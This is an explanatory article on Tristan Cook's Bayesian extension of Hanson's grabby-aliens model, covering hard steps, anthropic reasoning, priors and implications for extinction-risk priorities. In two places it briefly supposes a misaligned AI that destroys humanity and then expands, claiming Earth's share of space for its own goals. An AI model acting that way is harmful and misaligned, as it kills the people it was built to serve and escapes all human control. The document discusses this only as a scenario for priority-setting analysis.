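# Tristan Cook on grabby aliens and what they imply for AI, suffering risks and longtermist priorities

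## The grabby-aliens model and how Cook extended it

A grabby civilization spreads from its home star at a large fraction of the speed of light, visibly changes the space it takes over, and stops new civilizations from arising there. AI systems might run it. Nobody has observed one, but in 2021 the economist Robin Hanson and three co-authors argued that such civilizations are probably common on the largest scales, and that humanity's early appearance in the history of the universe is evidence for them. Tristan Cook's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (2022) rebuilds their argument as a Bayesian model. Cook starts with a probability distribution over each unknown, such as how hard intelligent life is to evolve, and updates it on what humanity observes. The update depends on a philosophical choice about how to reason from one's own existence, and the main options give opposite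 answers. Cook wanted the results to guide altruists who hope to improve the far future.

Cook studied mathematics at Warwick and Cambridge, and began the report during a 2021 summer fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a charity that tries to prevent suffering on astronomical scales. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former Lead Researcher there who mostly forecasts AI, supervised the work. Cook later studied how fast funders of AI safety should spend their money, and "evidential cooperation in large worlds", the idea that an agent may have reason to cooperate with distant agents it will never meet because their decisions correlate with its own. Clifton (2025) announced in *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* that Cook would take over running the organisation as Managing Director, and the Center's *Team* page still lists Cook in that post.

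### Why humanity looks early

The puzzle goes back to the physicist Brandon Carter, who noticed in 1983 that humans appeared on Earth at an odd time. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) retrace his reasoning in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. Evolution took about five billion years to produce humans, and the Sun lasts about ten. There is no obvious reason for those two figures to be so close. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, humans should have found themselves on a young Earth. If it usually takes far longer than a star lives, most planets never produce it, and the few that do tend to do so late. Carter chose the second explanation and attributed the difficulty to a few "hard steps". In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, Carter (2007) describes a hard step as one that is "against the odds within the allowed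 time".

A hard step is one that takes much longer on average than a planet stays habitable. If a step takes *a* years on average and the planet is habitable for *T* years, the chance that the step happens in time is close to *T*/*a*. The chance that *n* such steps all happen in time, one after another, is close to *T*ⁿ divided by *n*! and by the product of the *n* average times. Those average times are the same for similar planets, so the chance that such a planet produces intelligent life is roughly proportional to *T*ⁿ. A planet habitable for 50 billion years is therefore about 10ⁿ times likelier to produce intelligent life than one habitable for 5 billion, or about a million times likelier if there are six hard steps.

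The number of hard steps is uncertain, but Earth's history gives some evidence about it. On the rare planets that complete all the hard steps, the steps are evenly spaced on average, even if some are much harder than others, so the gaps between them suggest how many there were. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) used two such gaps in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. Earth will stay habitable for complex life for roughly another 1.1 billion years, which suggests about four steps, and life took perhaps 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests about twelve. They used six as a middle value.

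95% of stars outlast the Sun, and some live about 2,000 times as long. If their planets can host life, the power law implies that nearly all of the universe's intelligent life should appear there, most of it in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are both fewer than three hard steps and no planets that stay habitable beyond 50 billion years. With six hard steps, humanity would be in roughly the first tenth of arrivals even if planets stayed habitable for at most 10 billion years.

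Hanson and colleagues explain humanity's early appearance by proposing a deadline. If grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, later civilizations will have no free space to arise in. Anyone who sees an empty sky must therefore have appeared before the deadline, and humanity's date is ordinary among those observers. The obvious rival explanation is that planets around small, long-lived stars are sterile, either because of flares or because one side always faces the star. Hanson and colleagues reply that this explanation would work only if advanced life had to follow a path much like Earth's, and that ocean worlds, for instance, would escape most of these problems.

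The grabby-aliens model of Hanson et al. has three parameters: the number of hard steps, a constant that sets how often grabby civilizations appear, and a common expansion speed. Hanson et al. infer a high speed because nobody sees such civilizations. Slow expanders would appear large in the sky long before they arrived. Fast ones would arrive soon after their light, so they would already occupy most of the places from which they could be seen. In the fitted model, grabby civilizations control 40–50% of the universe today.

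All this depends on hard steps being real. Mills and colleagues propose that there were none, and that humans came late because Earth's surface conditions, including oxygen levels, first had to change over geological timescales. On that view, a planet with ten times the lifespan would not have a 10ⁿ advantage in producing intelligent life, and humanity would look much less early. They present this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not a refutation of it. Cook's approach depends less on hard steps than Hanson's, because it spreads probability over the number and difficulty of the steps and can let the data favour an easy path.

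### From planets to an unclaimed fraction of space

Cook's first quantity is the rate at which civilizations at humanity's level would arise if none ever got in another's way. The unit of space is a volume the size of the observable universe, since the whole universe may be infinite. (The affectable universe, the part that anything leaving Earth now could ever influence, is about 4.5% of that volume.) Written α(*t*), for a date *t* after the Big Bang, the rate is

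α(*t*) = *w* · γ(*t*) · *N* · ∫ *p*(*t*−*b*) · ρ(*b*) · [1 − *H*(*t*−*b*)] d*b*

The integral runs over the dates *b* at which suitable stars formed. For each date, Cook multiplies the star formation rate, ρ(*b*), by the share of planets still habitable after *t*−*b* years, 1 − *H*, and by the probability density, *p*, of evolution finishing its steps at that age. Outside the integral, *N* is the number of rocky planets, γ(*t*) is the share of habitable ones that could support advanced life at date *t* (radiation bursts may have made the early universe hostile), and *w* is the chance of passing every one-off test. One such test is whether a planet starts with the right chemistry, which it cannot acquire later.

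The second quantity is the fraction *f* of these civilizations that become grabby. Cook expects *f* to be substantial, because matter and energy are useful for almost any aim, and assumes it is at least 1%. A species' extinction need not lower *f*, since an AI that destroyed its makers and then expanded would still count as a grabby civilization.

Third comes the expansion speed *v*. Cook's prior has a median of half the speed of light, which draws on published designs for self-replicating probes. To get from speed to territory one has to allow for the stretching of space:

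*V*(*b*,*t*) = (4π/3) · [∫ *v*/*a*(*s*) d*s*]³, with *s* running from *b* to *t*

This is the volume of a sphere that began growing at date *b*. The scale factor, *a*(*s*), is the size of the universe at date *s* relative to today. Dividing by it converts the distance covered each year into the equivalent distance in today's universe. Measured this way, the sphere stops growing after about 150 billion years, whatever its speed, because the scale factor eventually grows exponentially.

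The pieces meet in the unclaimed fraction, *g*(*t*). Take any point in space. It is still free at date *t* if no grabby civilization started early enough, and near enough, to have reached it. When such starts happen independently at random and one expects *X* of them, the chance that there are none is e⁻ˣ. Hence

*g*(*t*) = exp( −∫ *f* · α(*b*) · *V*(*b*,*t*) d*b* ), with *b* running from 0 to *t*

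where *f* · α(*b*) is the rate at which grabby civilizations start out at date *b*, *V*(*b*,*t*) is the territory each would have covered by *t* (as a share of the observable-universe-sized unit), and the integral adds up all the starting dates. If the integral comes to 0.1, about 90% of space is free. At 1 it is 37%, and at 5 less than 1%.

Cook took this form from a 2015 paper by the physicist S. Jay Olson. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, derives the same exponential from scratch, and his figures show how abruptly the universe goes from mostly empty to mostly full. Suppose self-spreading probes could have set out from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang onward. At nearly the speed of light, they would have filled half the universe by now if one galaxy in a billion had ever launched any. At a tenth of light speed, it would take one in a million, because dividing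 the speed by ten divides each sphere's volume by a thousand.

The rate α includes civilizations that could never have arisen because another civilization already held their planet. Including them does not change the total volume claimed, because a sphere that starts inside another and grows at the same speed never gets outside it. Hanson (2022), in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, worries that Cook misses some of the variation in civilizations' sizes by using a formula where the earlier paper simulated civilizations blocking one another, but he doubts that this matters much. It should not affect *g*, which is exact if civilizations start independently and expand at the same speed, though it could affect estimates of how much territory a particular civilization ends up with.

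Multiplying α(*t*) by *g*(*t*) gives the rate at which civilizations actually appear. Cook then compares each set of parameter values with the evidence, which is that humanity exists 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, on a planet that has been habitable for about 4.5 billion years and has about one billion left, and sees no grabby civilization. Cook repeats every calculation with the last observation replaced by a weaker one, that humanity is not *inside* a grabby civilization, in case such civilizations hide or are hard to recognise. Cook does not count the silence of non-expanding aliens as evidence, because that would require guessing how long they last and how detectable they are.

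### Three ways to count oneself

This kind of evidence is peculiar because nobody could have existed to observe the alternative. Anthropic reasoning is the attempt to handle such evidence properly, but as Kipping remarks, there is no definitive theory of it. A small invented example shows how the different approaches work.

Suppose there are two possible worlds, each equally likely before we consider our own existence. The sparse world contains one civilization like ours, and the crowded world contains 1,000. All civilizations have equal populations until they expand.

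Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), we reason as if we were randomly drawn from all *possible* observers. We therefore weight each world by how many observers like us it contains. The crowded world has 1,000 times as many, so its odds rise from even to 1,000 to 1, and we should be 99.9% sure that we live there.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), we reason as if we were a random draw from the observers who *actually* exist in some reference class, the set of observers among whom we count ourselves. We then compare worlds by the share of the class that is like us, not the absolute number. Suppose the sparse world has 100 civilizations at our level in total, most of them arriving far in the future around long-lived stars, and the crowded world has 10,000, which a deadline forces to arrive at dates nearer ours. If the reference class is everyone in civilizations that have not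 yet expanded, observers like us make up 1% of it in the sparse world and 10% in the crowded one, so SSA favours the crowded world by 10 to 1. Hanson and colleagues argue in this way and, as Cook points out, use SSA with this class without saying so.

The class could also include people living inside grabby civilizations. If nobody expands in the sparse world, and the expanders in the crowded world hold as many people as a billion ordinary civilizations, the share of observers like us stays at one in a hundred in the sparse world but drops to about one in a million in the crowded one. SSA then favours the sparse world by about 10,000 to 1. If the class includes only observers exactly like us, the share is 100% in both worlds, so the odds stay even. SSA does not determine which class is right.

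Anthropic decision theory (ADT), which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2011, does not estimate which world we are probably in. It keeps the prior odds and selects the policy with the best results, given that all our exact copies will follow it too. Suppose each civilization like ours contains one such copy, who must choose between two projects. One does 1 unit of good, but only in the crowded world, and the other does 100 units, but only in the sparse one. A total utilitarian, who values the sum of welfare, values the first policy at ½ × 1,000 × 1 = 500 and the second at ½ × 1 × 100 = 50, and so acts as if the world is crowded. An average utilitarian, who values mean welfare per individual, acts as if the world is sparse, because in the crowded world the gain is spread over the population of a billion civilizations and is almost zero. The two can therefore choose different projects even if they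 agree on every fact and probability.

Cook prefers this approach and calls the quantity it compares "decision-worthiness". This is the prior credence in a world, multiplied by the number of one's copies there who can make a difference and by what is at stake for each. It measures how far one should *act* as if a world were real, rather than how strongly one should believe in it.

### The priors

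Cook's model has eight unknowns, and with this many, badly chosen starting probabilities can produce almost any result. In the table, "log-uniform" means that every factor of ten within the range gets the same probability.

| Unknown | Cook's main prior |
|---|---|
| Number of hard steps (*n*) | Three versions, up to 20 steps |
| Average time each step takes | Log-uniform for each step, from 1 billion to 10²⁹ years |
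| Total time taken by easier steps | Log-uniform, 0.1 to 4.5 billion years |
| Chance of passing all one-off tests (*w*) | Up to 1, with low values progressively less likely |
| Longest time any planet stays habitable | About 5 to 20,000 billion years, weighted toward short times |
| Habitability of the early universe relative to today | Log-uniform, 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.99 |
| Fraction of civilizations that become grabby (*f*) | 1% to 100%, weighted toward high values |
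| Expansion speed (*v*) | 1% to 100% of light speed, median 50% |

The three versions differ only in the number of hard steps and, as a result, in the steps' average difficulty. The "bullish" prior favours few steps and therefore many civilizations, the "bearish" prior favours many steps and few civilizations, and the "balanced" prior sits between them. Cook tuned the balanced prior to resemble a 2018 estimate by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord. It has a median of about one civilization ever arising per observable-universe-sized volume. The bearish prior assigns 16% of its probability to worlds where light from grabby civilizations would already fill every sky, which the evidence immediately rules out. The balanced prior assigns 26% to such worlds, and the bullish prior 44%.

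Hanson objected to several of these choices. Cook's prior for the longest habitable time has a median of about 10 billion years, while Hanson puts the median planet's lifetime at 5,000 billion. The priors on hard steps have medians of zero, one and three, and do not account for the evidence that has led other researchers to higher numbers. Cook's priors also leave out slow expansion and the possibility that a great many civilizations stay quiet for each one that turns grabby. In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum version, Cook conceded the point about other evidence for hard steps, calling the original prior "naive", and told another reader that many of the priors "aren't super well founded".

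Cook's defence is to run the model again with deliberately uninformative priors. The number of hard steps is uniform from 1 to 30, and almost everything else is log-uniform. The average step time runs up to 10⁴⁹ years, the chance of passing the one-off tests goes down to 10⁻³⁰, and the longest habitable time ranges from 5 to 20,000 billion years, which moves its median to around 300 billion. Cook reports that the main conclusions survive, though for SSA and for average utilitarians they remain sensitive to the lower bound on the longest habitable time. The second run goes a good way toward answering the complaint about hard steps and planet lifetimes. It does less for the other complaints, because it still sets the grabby fraction to at least 1% and the expansion speed to at least 1% of light speed. Hanson and colleagues discuss cases with more than a thousand quiet civilizations for every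 grabby one, to which both sets of priors give zero probability.

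## Would others settle space if Earth's civilization did not?

Under two of the approaches that Cook compares, others would almost certainly settle space if Earth's civilization did not. Under the remaining approaches, they probably would not. The table shows the chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe, given that no grabby civilization is visible today. For anthropic decision theory (ADT), the figures are betting weights rather than probabilities.

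| Approach | Bullish prior | Balanced prior | Bearish prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | below 0.1% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| ADT, total utilitarian | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| SSA, counting only civilizations that have not expanded | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| SSA, counting all observers | 68% | 89% | 95% |
| ADT, average utilitarian | 70% | 89% | 94% |

The choice of prior matters much less than the choice of approach. Even with the bullish prior, the chance that humanity is alone rises from only about 20% to 64% or more in the last three rows.

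### Why there might be many neighbours

The self-indication assumption (SIA) favours worlds with many observers like us, and that number first rises and then falls as life gets easier. Suppose that *N* civilizations like ours would arise in each observable-universe-sized volume if none got in another's way. By the formula for unclaimed space, a fraction exp(−*kN*) of them find their region still free, where *k* is proportional to the fraction *f* of civilizations that become grabby and to the cube of their speed *v*. The number that actually exist is therefore

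*N* · exp(−*kN*)

The number of observers like us is largest when *kN* = 1, where 37% of space is still free. A world with a million times fewer civilizations than that has about 370,000 times fewer observers like us, and under SIA its odds fall by the same factor. Only a prior that extremely strongly favored an empty universe would outweigh this.

In *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, Olson and Ord (2021) apply the same reasoning to beliefs about *f* and *v*. If every order of magnitude of *N* is equally likely beforehand, adding up the weights over all values of *N* gives 1/*k*. So they divide the prior probability of each *f* by *f*, and that of each *v* by *v*³, and rescale. Someone who starts out evenly split between a top speed of 0.1 and one of 0.9 times the speed of light becomes 99.9% sure of the slower one. A perfect survey of the sky that found no grabby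 civilizations would cancel the shift toward lower speeds, but not the shift toward lower *f*.

Cook finds the same shift toward low *f*, the fraction of civilizations that expand. This does not make neighbours scarcer, because SIA favours worlds where *kN* is near 1. If a smaller fraction of civilizations expand, more must arise, and the universe ends up about as full. The shift is still bad news for humanity. Olson and Ord break *f* down into the chances of clearing each independent hurdle that all civilizations face, and the same penalty applies to each chance, including that of surviving long enough to expand.

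They also propose a test. If very fast spacecraft prove practical, SIA's prediction of low speeds looks wrong, and the gloomy forecast for human survival loses its support too. But they leave open what fraction of grabby civilizations existing telescopes would have noticed. If telescopes would have noticed nearly all of them, SIA no longer predicts low speeds, which leaves little to test.

ADT with total utilitarianism also favours acting as if there are neighbours, as Lukas Finnveden had found in 2019. Cook's formula for a world's decision-worthiness is

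prior × *f* × *C* × *V*

Here *C* is the number of civilizations like ours that arise, each containing one copy of the person deciding, and *V* is the territory each grabby one ends up with once its neighbours have taken theirs. Multiplying *f*, *C* and *V* gives all the space that the copies' civilizations will control. When civilizations are rare, doubling their number doubles *C* and barely changes *V*, so the weight doubles. When space is crowded, doubling their number also roughly halves *V*, so the weight stays about the same.

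The formula leaves out copies whose civilizations never expand and copies in short-lived simulations, because much less is at stake for them. Leaving them out makes sense only if today's choices still have effects when expansion begins. Otherwise, the size of the future territory doesn't matter. Cook thinks the effects could last that long, for instance through values locked into an advanced AI.

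Two example worlds show how much a universe with alien civilizations can differ under SIA and ADT. The first is the one, out of a million random draws from the model, that made the observations most likely. The second is a world that a total utilitarian using ADT would bet on.

| | Best fit to the observations | A total utilitarian's bet |
|---|---|---|
| Hard steps, and average time for each | 5 steps, 75 billion years | 8 steps, 23 billion years |
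| Civilizations that become grabby | 2.5% | 90% |
| Expansion speed (share of light speed) | 80% | 85% |
| Grabby civilizations per observable-universe-sized volume | about 7,000 | about 150 |
| Share of the affectable universe that Earth's civilization takes | 0.1% | 31% |
| Grabby civilizations larger than Earth's | 62% | about 20% |
| Median wait until one is visible from Earth | 1.5 billion years | 20 billion years |

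In the first world, Earth's civilization would almost certainly hold the whole Laniakea Supercluster, with at least 100,000 galaxies, but that would be a tiny part of what it could have reached alone. If it did not expand, others would take nearly everything. In the second world, it would get 49% of what it could have reached alone. The worlds differ because under SIA, civilizations count however little space they get, while the total utilitarian also multiplies by territory and by the chance of expanding, which favours fewer and larger civilizations, most of which do expand.

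### Why there might be none

An average utilitarian has to divide by *G*, the share of space that all grabby civilizations eventually hold:

prior × *f* × *C* × *V* / *G*

Cook assumes that grabby civilizations create people in proportion to their resources, so *G* measures the population over which any gain is averaged. When civilizations are rare, doubling their number doubles both *G* and *C* and leaves the weight unchanged, so having more copies is no longer an advantage. Apart from the prior, the weight then depends on the share of all settled space that belongs to civilizations like ours, which arose at our date on a planet like Earth. That share is largest if no planet stays habitable much longer than Earth does, because long-lived planets may otherwise produce most of the universe's civilizations.

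The self-sampling assumption (SSA) leads to a similar result, also through a cancellation. If the reference class is everyone in civilizations that have not yet expanded, Cook scores each world by the number of civilizations like ours divided by the number of all civilizations, so multiplying both numbers by a thousand leaves the score unchanged. This is a strong point in SSA's favour, because a hypothesis scores higher only for making our own situation more ordinary, not for filling the universe with people. Our situation is quite ordinary in an empty universe with short-lived planets, and such a universe also explains why we see no aliens.

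Adding people who live inside grabby civilizations to the reference class strengthens the case that we are alone. Barta (2023), in *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox*, argues that Hanson has no good reason to leave them out. If such civilizations fill the universe with observers, a randomly chosen observer should expect to be one of them. Knowing that we are not doesn't justify excluding them, since Hanson counts observers around red dwarfs even though we know we don't orbit one.Perhaps expanding civilizations contain very few observers because unconscious machines do the expanding, but Barta finds this hard to believe of anything that fills so much space.

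Grabby civilizations might also run simulations containing observers like us, who could then outnumber the unsimulated ones. Cook tried several versions of this, and SIA and SSA still led to opposite conclusions. Under the balanced prior, the probability that we are alone was never more than 0.2% with SIA and never less than 85% with SSA.

### Hanson's deadline and Cook's objection

Hanson and colleagues also use SSA-style reasoning, but they expect other civilizations to settle space. Their best argument is that a single mechanism, the deadline grabby civilizations set for others to appear, explains why we arose so early, why we live on a short-lived planet and why we see no aliens.

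Cook's results give this some support. The crowded example world has such a deadline, with nearly all its grabby civilizations appearing between 10 and 18 billion years after the Big Bang. It fits the observations best under both SSA and SIA. SSA still favours solitude overall because only a narrow range of parameter values produces a deadline at the right time, while a great many produce an empty universe.

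Cook also says the 2021 paper changes its reference class midway. To estimate the number of hard steps, it treats Earth as typical of planets that stay habitable for about five billion years. To show that humanity is early, it compares humanity with all civilizations, including any on planets that last thousands of times longer. If one keeps to the narrow class, the evidence favours roughly three to eight hard steps, but humanity is no longer very early, because star formation is winding down and all life on such planets will appear within about 50 billion years. If one keeps to the broad class and believes in long-lived planets, the evidence favours a single hard step, since with more steps almost everyone would live on a long-lived planet.

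In *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument* (July 2022), Hanson replies that this last calculation has no deadline, so it only repeats his paper's point that without a deadline one must give up the assumption of either many hard steps or long-lived planets. Cook's full model does allow for a deadline, but Hanson objects that its priors give very little weight to the combination in dispute.

He then separates two reasons why living on a short-lived planet is evidence against long-lived ones. The first is that if the maximum habitable time is longer, more of the universe's planets are unlike Earth, which lowers the odds by a factor of ten for every hundredfold increase in that time. The second, the power law of hard steps, is much stronger, but Hanson argues that a deadline cancels it.

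Cook replied on the Effective Altruism Forum with a simplified model in which a deadline cancels only part of the advantage of long-lived planets. If the universe became habitable 5 billion years after the Big Bang and grabby civilizations fill it by 20 billion, a long-lived planet could have 15 billion years to produce a civilization, three times as long as Earth. With six hard steps, it would still be 3⁶, or about 700, times as likely as Earth to succeed. In one comparison, parameter values that gave about 5,200 grabby civilizations by 20 billion years made our observations 10,000 times less likely than nearby values that gave almost none.

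Hanson is right that a calculation without a deadline cannot show that long-lived planets and many hard steps are incompatible. Cook is also right that a deadline billions of years away does not make Earth a typical birthplace, and that the 2021 paper relies on two different comparisons. Neither argument determines how much prior credence to give long-lived habitable planets, and the SSA answer is very sensitive to that.

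### Can planets of red dwarfs support advanced life?

Cook tried several other priors for the longest time that any planet stays habitable. One had a median of 500 billion years and only a 0.3% chance of a maximum below 10 billion. Under SSA, the chance of being alone was still 58%, and the chance of a maximum below 10 billion years rose from 0.3% to 55%. With the uninformative priors and a maximum of at least 30 billion years, the chance of being alone was 59%, or 40% if grabby civilizations might be hiding. Cook told a commenter that these figures drop to about 30% and 10% for someone certain that planets stay habitable for even longer. So SSA can support Hanson's conclusion only for someone already very sure that there are long-lived planets. How long planets stay habitable also matters for average utilitarians using ADT. It hardly matters for people using SIA or for total utilitarians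 using ADT, because they expect neighbours either way.

The candidates are orange dwarfs, which last 15 to 30 billion years, and red dwarfs, which can last up to 20,000 billion. A planet must orbit close to a red dwarf to be warm enough for liquid water, and this exposes it to the star's flares. Astronomers are now using the James Webb Space Telescope to find out whether such planets keep their atmospheres.

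The best-studied system is TRAPPIST-1, a red dwarf about 40 light-years away with seven rocky planets, three of them in the habitable zone. Rathcke and Buchhave (2026), in *Detecting atmospheres in the presence of stellar contamination*, looked for signs of gases around the second planet, c, in starlight recorded during four of its crossings of the star. Spots on the star can produce similar signals, so they first measured how often this happened in 17 crossings by the innermost planet, b, which appears to be bare rock. They found no sign of an atmosphere on c. The results rule out a cloudless atmosphere of pure carbon dioxide at a tenth of Earth's surface pressure or more, and one of nitrogen with 1% carbon dioxide at about Earth's pressure.

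Planet e is more relevant because it lies in the habitable zone and is 0.92 times as wide as Earth. Espinoza and colleagues (2025), in *JWST-TST DREAMS*, observed it crossing its star four times and ruled out an atmosphere made mostly of hydrogen. In a companion paper, Glidden and colleagues (2025) examined which heavier atmospheres remain possible. As of June 2026, nobody had confirmed that the planet has an atmosphere, according to Crane (2026), in *Atmosfera di casa*.

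Results for planets of other red dwarfs are mostly discouraging. Rathcke and Buchhave list more than a dozen studies. Most found dark, bare rock, but there were tentative hints of an atmosphere on LHS 1478 b and L 98-59 b. A review, *Stellar impact on exoplanetary atmospheric evolution and habitability* (2026), notes that even planets in a red dwarf's habitable zone may have received far more X-ray and ultraviolet radiation than Earth, perhaps too much to keep an atmosphere. Another, *Exploration of Exoplanet Atmospheres with the James Webb Space Telescope* (2026), concludes that only the most massive rocky planets of red dwarfs are likely to have kept an atmosphere.

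But most of the planets observed so far are much hotter than Earth. *GJ 3929 b as the First Complete Rocky Worlds DDT Data Set* (2026) describes a 500-hour survey of more temperate ones that is still under way. The survey measures the heat each planet gives off, but spectra of this heat may not be enough to determine surface pressure, according to *A Climate-Constrained Bayesian Inverse Method for JWST Rocky Exoplanet Eclipse Spectra* (2026).

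Even if observations of red-dwarf planets keep finding bare rock, they might not resolve Hanson's puzzle of why humanity is so early, because that would require ruling out long-lived planets almost completely. Suppose there are six hard steps, each taking far longer than 500 billion years on average. A planet habitable for 500 billion years is then 100⁶, or a trillion, times more likely to produce a civilization than one habitable for 5 billion. If only one red-dwarf planet in a billion were habitable for that long, such planets would still produce nearly all civilizations. Even when Hanson and colleagues gave planets of heavier stars a large advantage, humanity was still in the first 1% of arrivals with as few as two hard steps, if the longest habitable time was above a trillion years.

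A commenter on Cook's report pointed out that the power law can also make civilizations less likely around red dwarfs. If their planets have less living space or less usable energy, evolution gets fewer attempts at each hard step. A planet with a tenth of Earth's biological activity would be a million times less likely to complete six hard steps in the same time. Cook agreed that including this would weaken the case for neighbours under SSA.

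These calculations all assume hard steps. Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any, but acknowledge some evidence for them. They find that the gaps between the five most popular candidates (the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans) average 0.84 billion years and are even enough to fit the theory. They reply that a step can look unique without being improbable, for example because other lineages that took it died out, and that slow changes in Earth's environment could explain the spacing. If they are right, Hanson's case for a deadline is much weaker, but it would not follow that humanity is alone, because without hard steps civilizations would be rare only if some one-off obstacle kept them rare.

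### Cook's own choice

Cook prefers ADT and also finds forms of total utilitarianism more appealing than the average view, at least for finite worlds. Someone who accepts both should act as if others will settle space, whatever astronomers learn about red dwarfs. But Cook thinks the world is probably infinite. If total welfare is already infinite, nothing anyone does can change it, so every action looks equally good. Some solutions to this problem don't maximise a total and behave more like average utilitarianism, which could again favour acting as if we are alone. Cook adds that the prospect of trade might lead even average utilitarians to act as if we have neighbours, and that the family of decision theories that includes ADT has unsolved problems.

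## Preventing extinction or improving the values that spread

In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that at least 100 trillion potential human lives are lost for every second that settling space is delayed, because stars burn away unused. He called this "astronomical waste". Never settling space would be far worse than settling it late, so Bostrom concluded that a total utilitarian should put reducing existential risk ahead of everything else. (An existential risk is one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life, or to destroy most of its potential for good.) His argument rests on the assumption that if Earth's civilization never settles space, nobody will.

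Cook notes that grabby neighbours could weaken or strengthen this argument. If they share our values, they may put space to good use even if no grabby civilization ever comes from Earth. If they would use it for something terrible, there is more to lose. This matters only under the approaches that favour neighbours, which are SIA and ADT with total utilitarianism. Cook does not conclude that extinction matters less.

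The cause of extinction matters too, since Cook's model allows a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from what its makers wanted) to become grabby after destroying humanity. Such an AI might use Earth's share of space for its own goals and keep out any neighbour with better values, whereas a pandemic that killed everyone would leave that space to others.

### How much would others take?

Lukas Finnveden estimated this in 2019, assuming probes that travel at 80% of the speed of light. Finnveden simulated civilizations spreading through all the galaxies from which probes could ever meet ours, and averaged the results using SIA. On average, others had already taken 95% of the reachable universe by the time probes from Earth arrived. Of the remaining 5%, others would eventually have taken about 64% (rounded to 70% in Finnveden's summary) if Earth's civilization had not existed. Different assumptions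 about planets and speeds gave shares from about 50% to 80%.

Finnveden did not think Earth's small share should change anyone's priorities. It makes the future 20 times smaller, but estimates of how much the future could contain already differ by tens of orders of magnitude. The 64% matters more in practice because it affects how much our survival adds.

Maxime Riché began a series of posts on this with *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025). Riché proposes that other civilizations will claim most of the resources whether or not Earth's civilization expands, and that they will produce about as much value with those resources as Earth's would. Riché argues that if both hypotheses are true, longtermists (people who prioritize the far future) should worry less about whether Earth's civilization expands and more about what it does if it expands. Cook gave feedback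 on the introduction, but these conclusions are Riché's.

To test the first hypothesis, Riché used Cook's results as a best guess and Finnveden's as a conservative alternative. One of Cook's graphs shows how much of Earth's territory would stay unclaimed without us, with possible worlds weighted by their decision-worthiness to a total utilitarian. Riché measured the areas on the graph and found that, on average, 16% would stay unclaimed and others would take 84%. These figures depend on whose decisions one counts along with one's own.

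| Whose decisions count | Share of Earth's territory that others would take |
|---|---|
| Only one's own | Below 50% on Cook's estimates, below 1% on Finnveden's |
| Those of exact copies too | 84% on Cook's estimates, 64% on Finnveden's |
| Those of near-copies, who may live at other dates | Probably more than with exact copies |
| Those of everyone who shapes a grabby civilization | Probably more than with exact copies |

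The first row suits causal decision theory, which considers only what one's own action causes. The other rows suit ADT and similar theories. Exact copies of us must all live at our date under an empty sky, so they become rare when space is crowded. Near-copies could have lived earlier, before the sky filled up, so crowded worlds lose less weight when near-copies are counted too.

Riché suggests that someone unsure which row to use should mostly ignore the first, because copies multiply the stakes in the others, but admits that this reasoning is not fully rigorous. It would let even a very unlikely theory determine the decision if the stakes under that theory were large enough. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, raises the same problem for some ways of weighing moral theories against each other, which would let ever more extreme theories dominate.

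Even if the second row is right, the 84% figure depends on total utilitarianism. With SSA, or with ADT and average utilitarianism, Cook's balanced prior gives at most a 15% chance that other civilizations exist, so on average they would take no more than about 15% of Earth's share.

Riché also considers what would happen to resources before another civilization arrived. Some stars would burn out, which might lower the 84% to about 79%. A second civilization could also evolve on Earth after ours, which would raise the figure. In a 2023 exchange with Toby Ord, the philosopher William MacAskill said one could reasonably put 90% on another technological species evolving if humans died out, and 90% on aliens settling the solar systems that we would otherwise settle. In those cases, the resources would be used whether or not humans survived, so preventing extinction would only change how they are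 used.

The first 90% is hard to reconcile with hard steps. In Cook's two example worlds, a hard step takes 75 or 23 billion years on average, so the chance of repeating even one in Earth's remaining billion years is about 1% or 4%. Another technological species would be likely to evolve only if the catastrophe spared animals whose ancestors had already completed every hard step.

Ord replied that he thought we were more likely to be alone in the affectable universe, though he found the alternative plausible enough to be worth analysing. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, he measures the value of humanity's future as the area under a curve that shows its value at each moment. If others would take over the same resources, humanity adds only the area under its own curve minus the area under theirs. Ord's view that we are probably alone agrees with what Cook gets from SSA and conflicts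 sharply with SIA, whose consequences Ord had worked out with Olson. But someone who holds this view can still have something to subtract. Someone who is 60% sure that we are alone, and expects others to take 84% of Earth's share if we are not, should expect them to take up to about 34% of it.

### What would survival be worth?

Finnveden's way of putting these pieces together gives a simple formula. If Earth's civilization survives and expands instead of leaving its space to others, the gain is

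*V* × (*h* − *s* × *a*)

*V* is the volume that Earth's civilization would take, and *s* is the share of it that other civilizations would take if Earth's didn't. *h* is the average value per unit of space under Earth's civilization, and *a* is the average under the others. If no others would come, *s* is zero and the gain is *V* × *h*.

As an illustration, take Riché's figure of 0.84 for *s*, and suppose that *h* is positive:

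| How well others would use the space | Value of survival, compared with an otherwise empty universe |
|---|---|
| As well as we would (*a* = *h*) | 16% |
| Half as well (*a* = *h*/2) | 58% |
| For nothing of value (*a* = 0) | 100% |
| As badly as we would use it well (*a* = −*h*) | 184% |

The gain from improving what Earth's civilization does with its space doesn't depend on *s* or *a*, because Earth's civilization holds the space either way. If *h* rises by a tenth, the gain is a tenth of *V* × *h*, multiplied by the chance of survival if survival is uncertain. In the first row, preventing extinction therefore loses about five-sixths of its value, while improving the future loses none. Work on survival would have to be about six times as effective as before to compete equally with work on improving the future.

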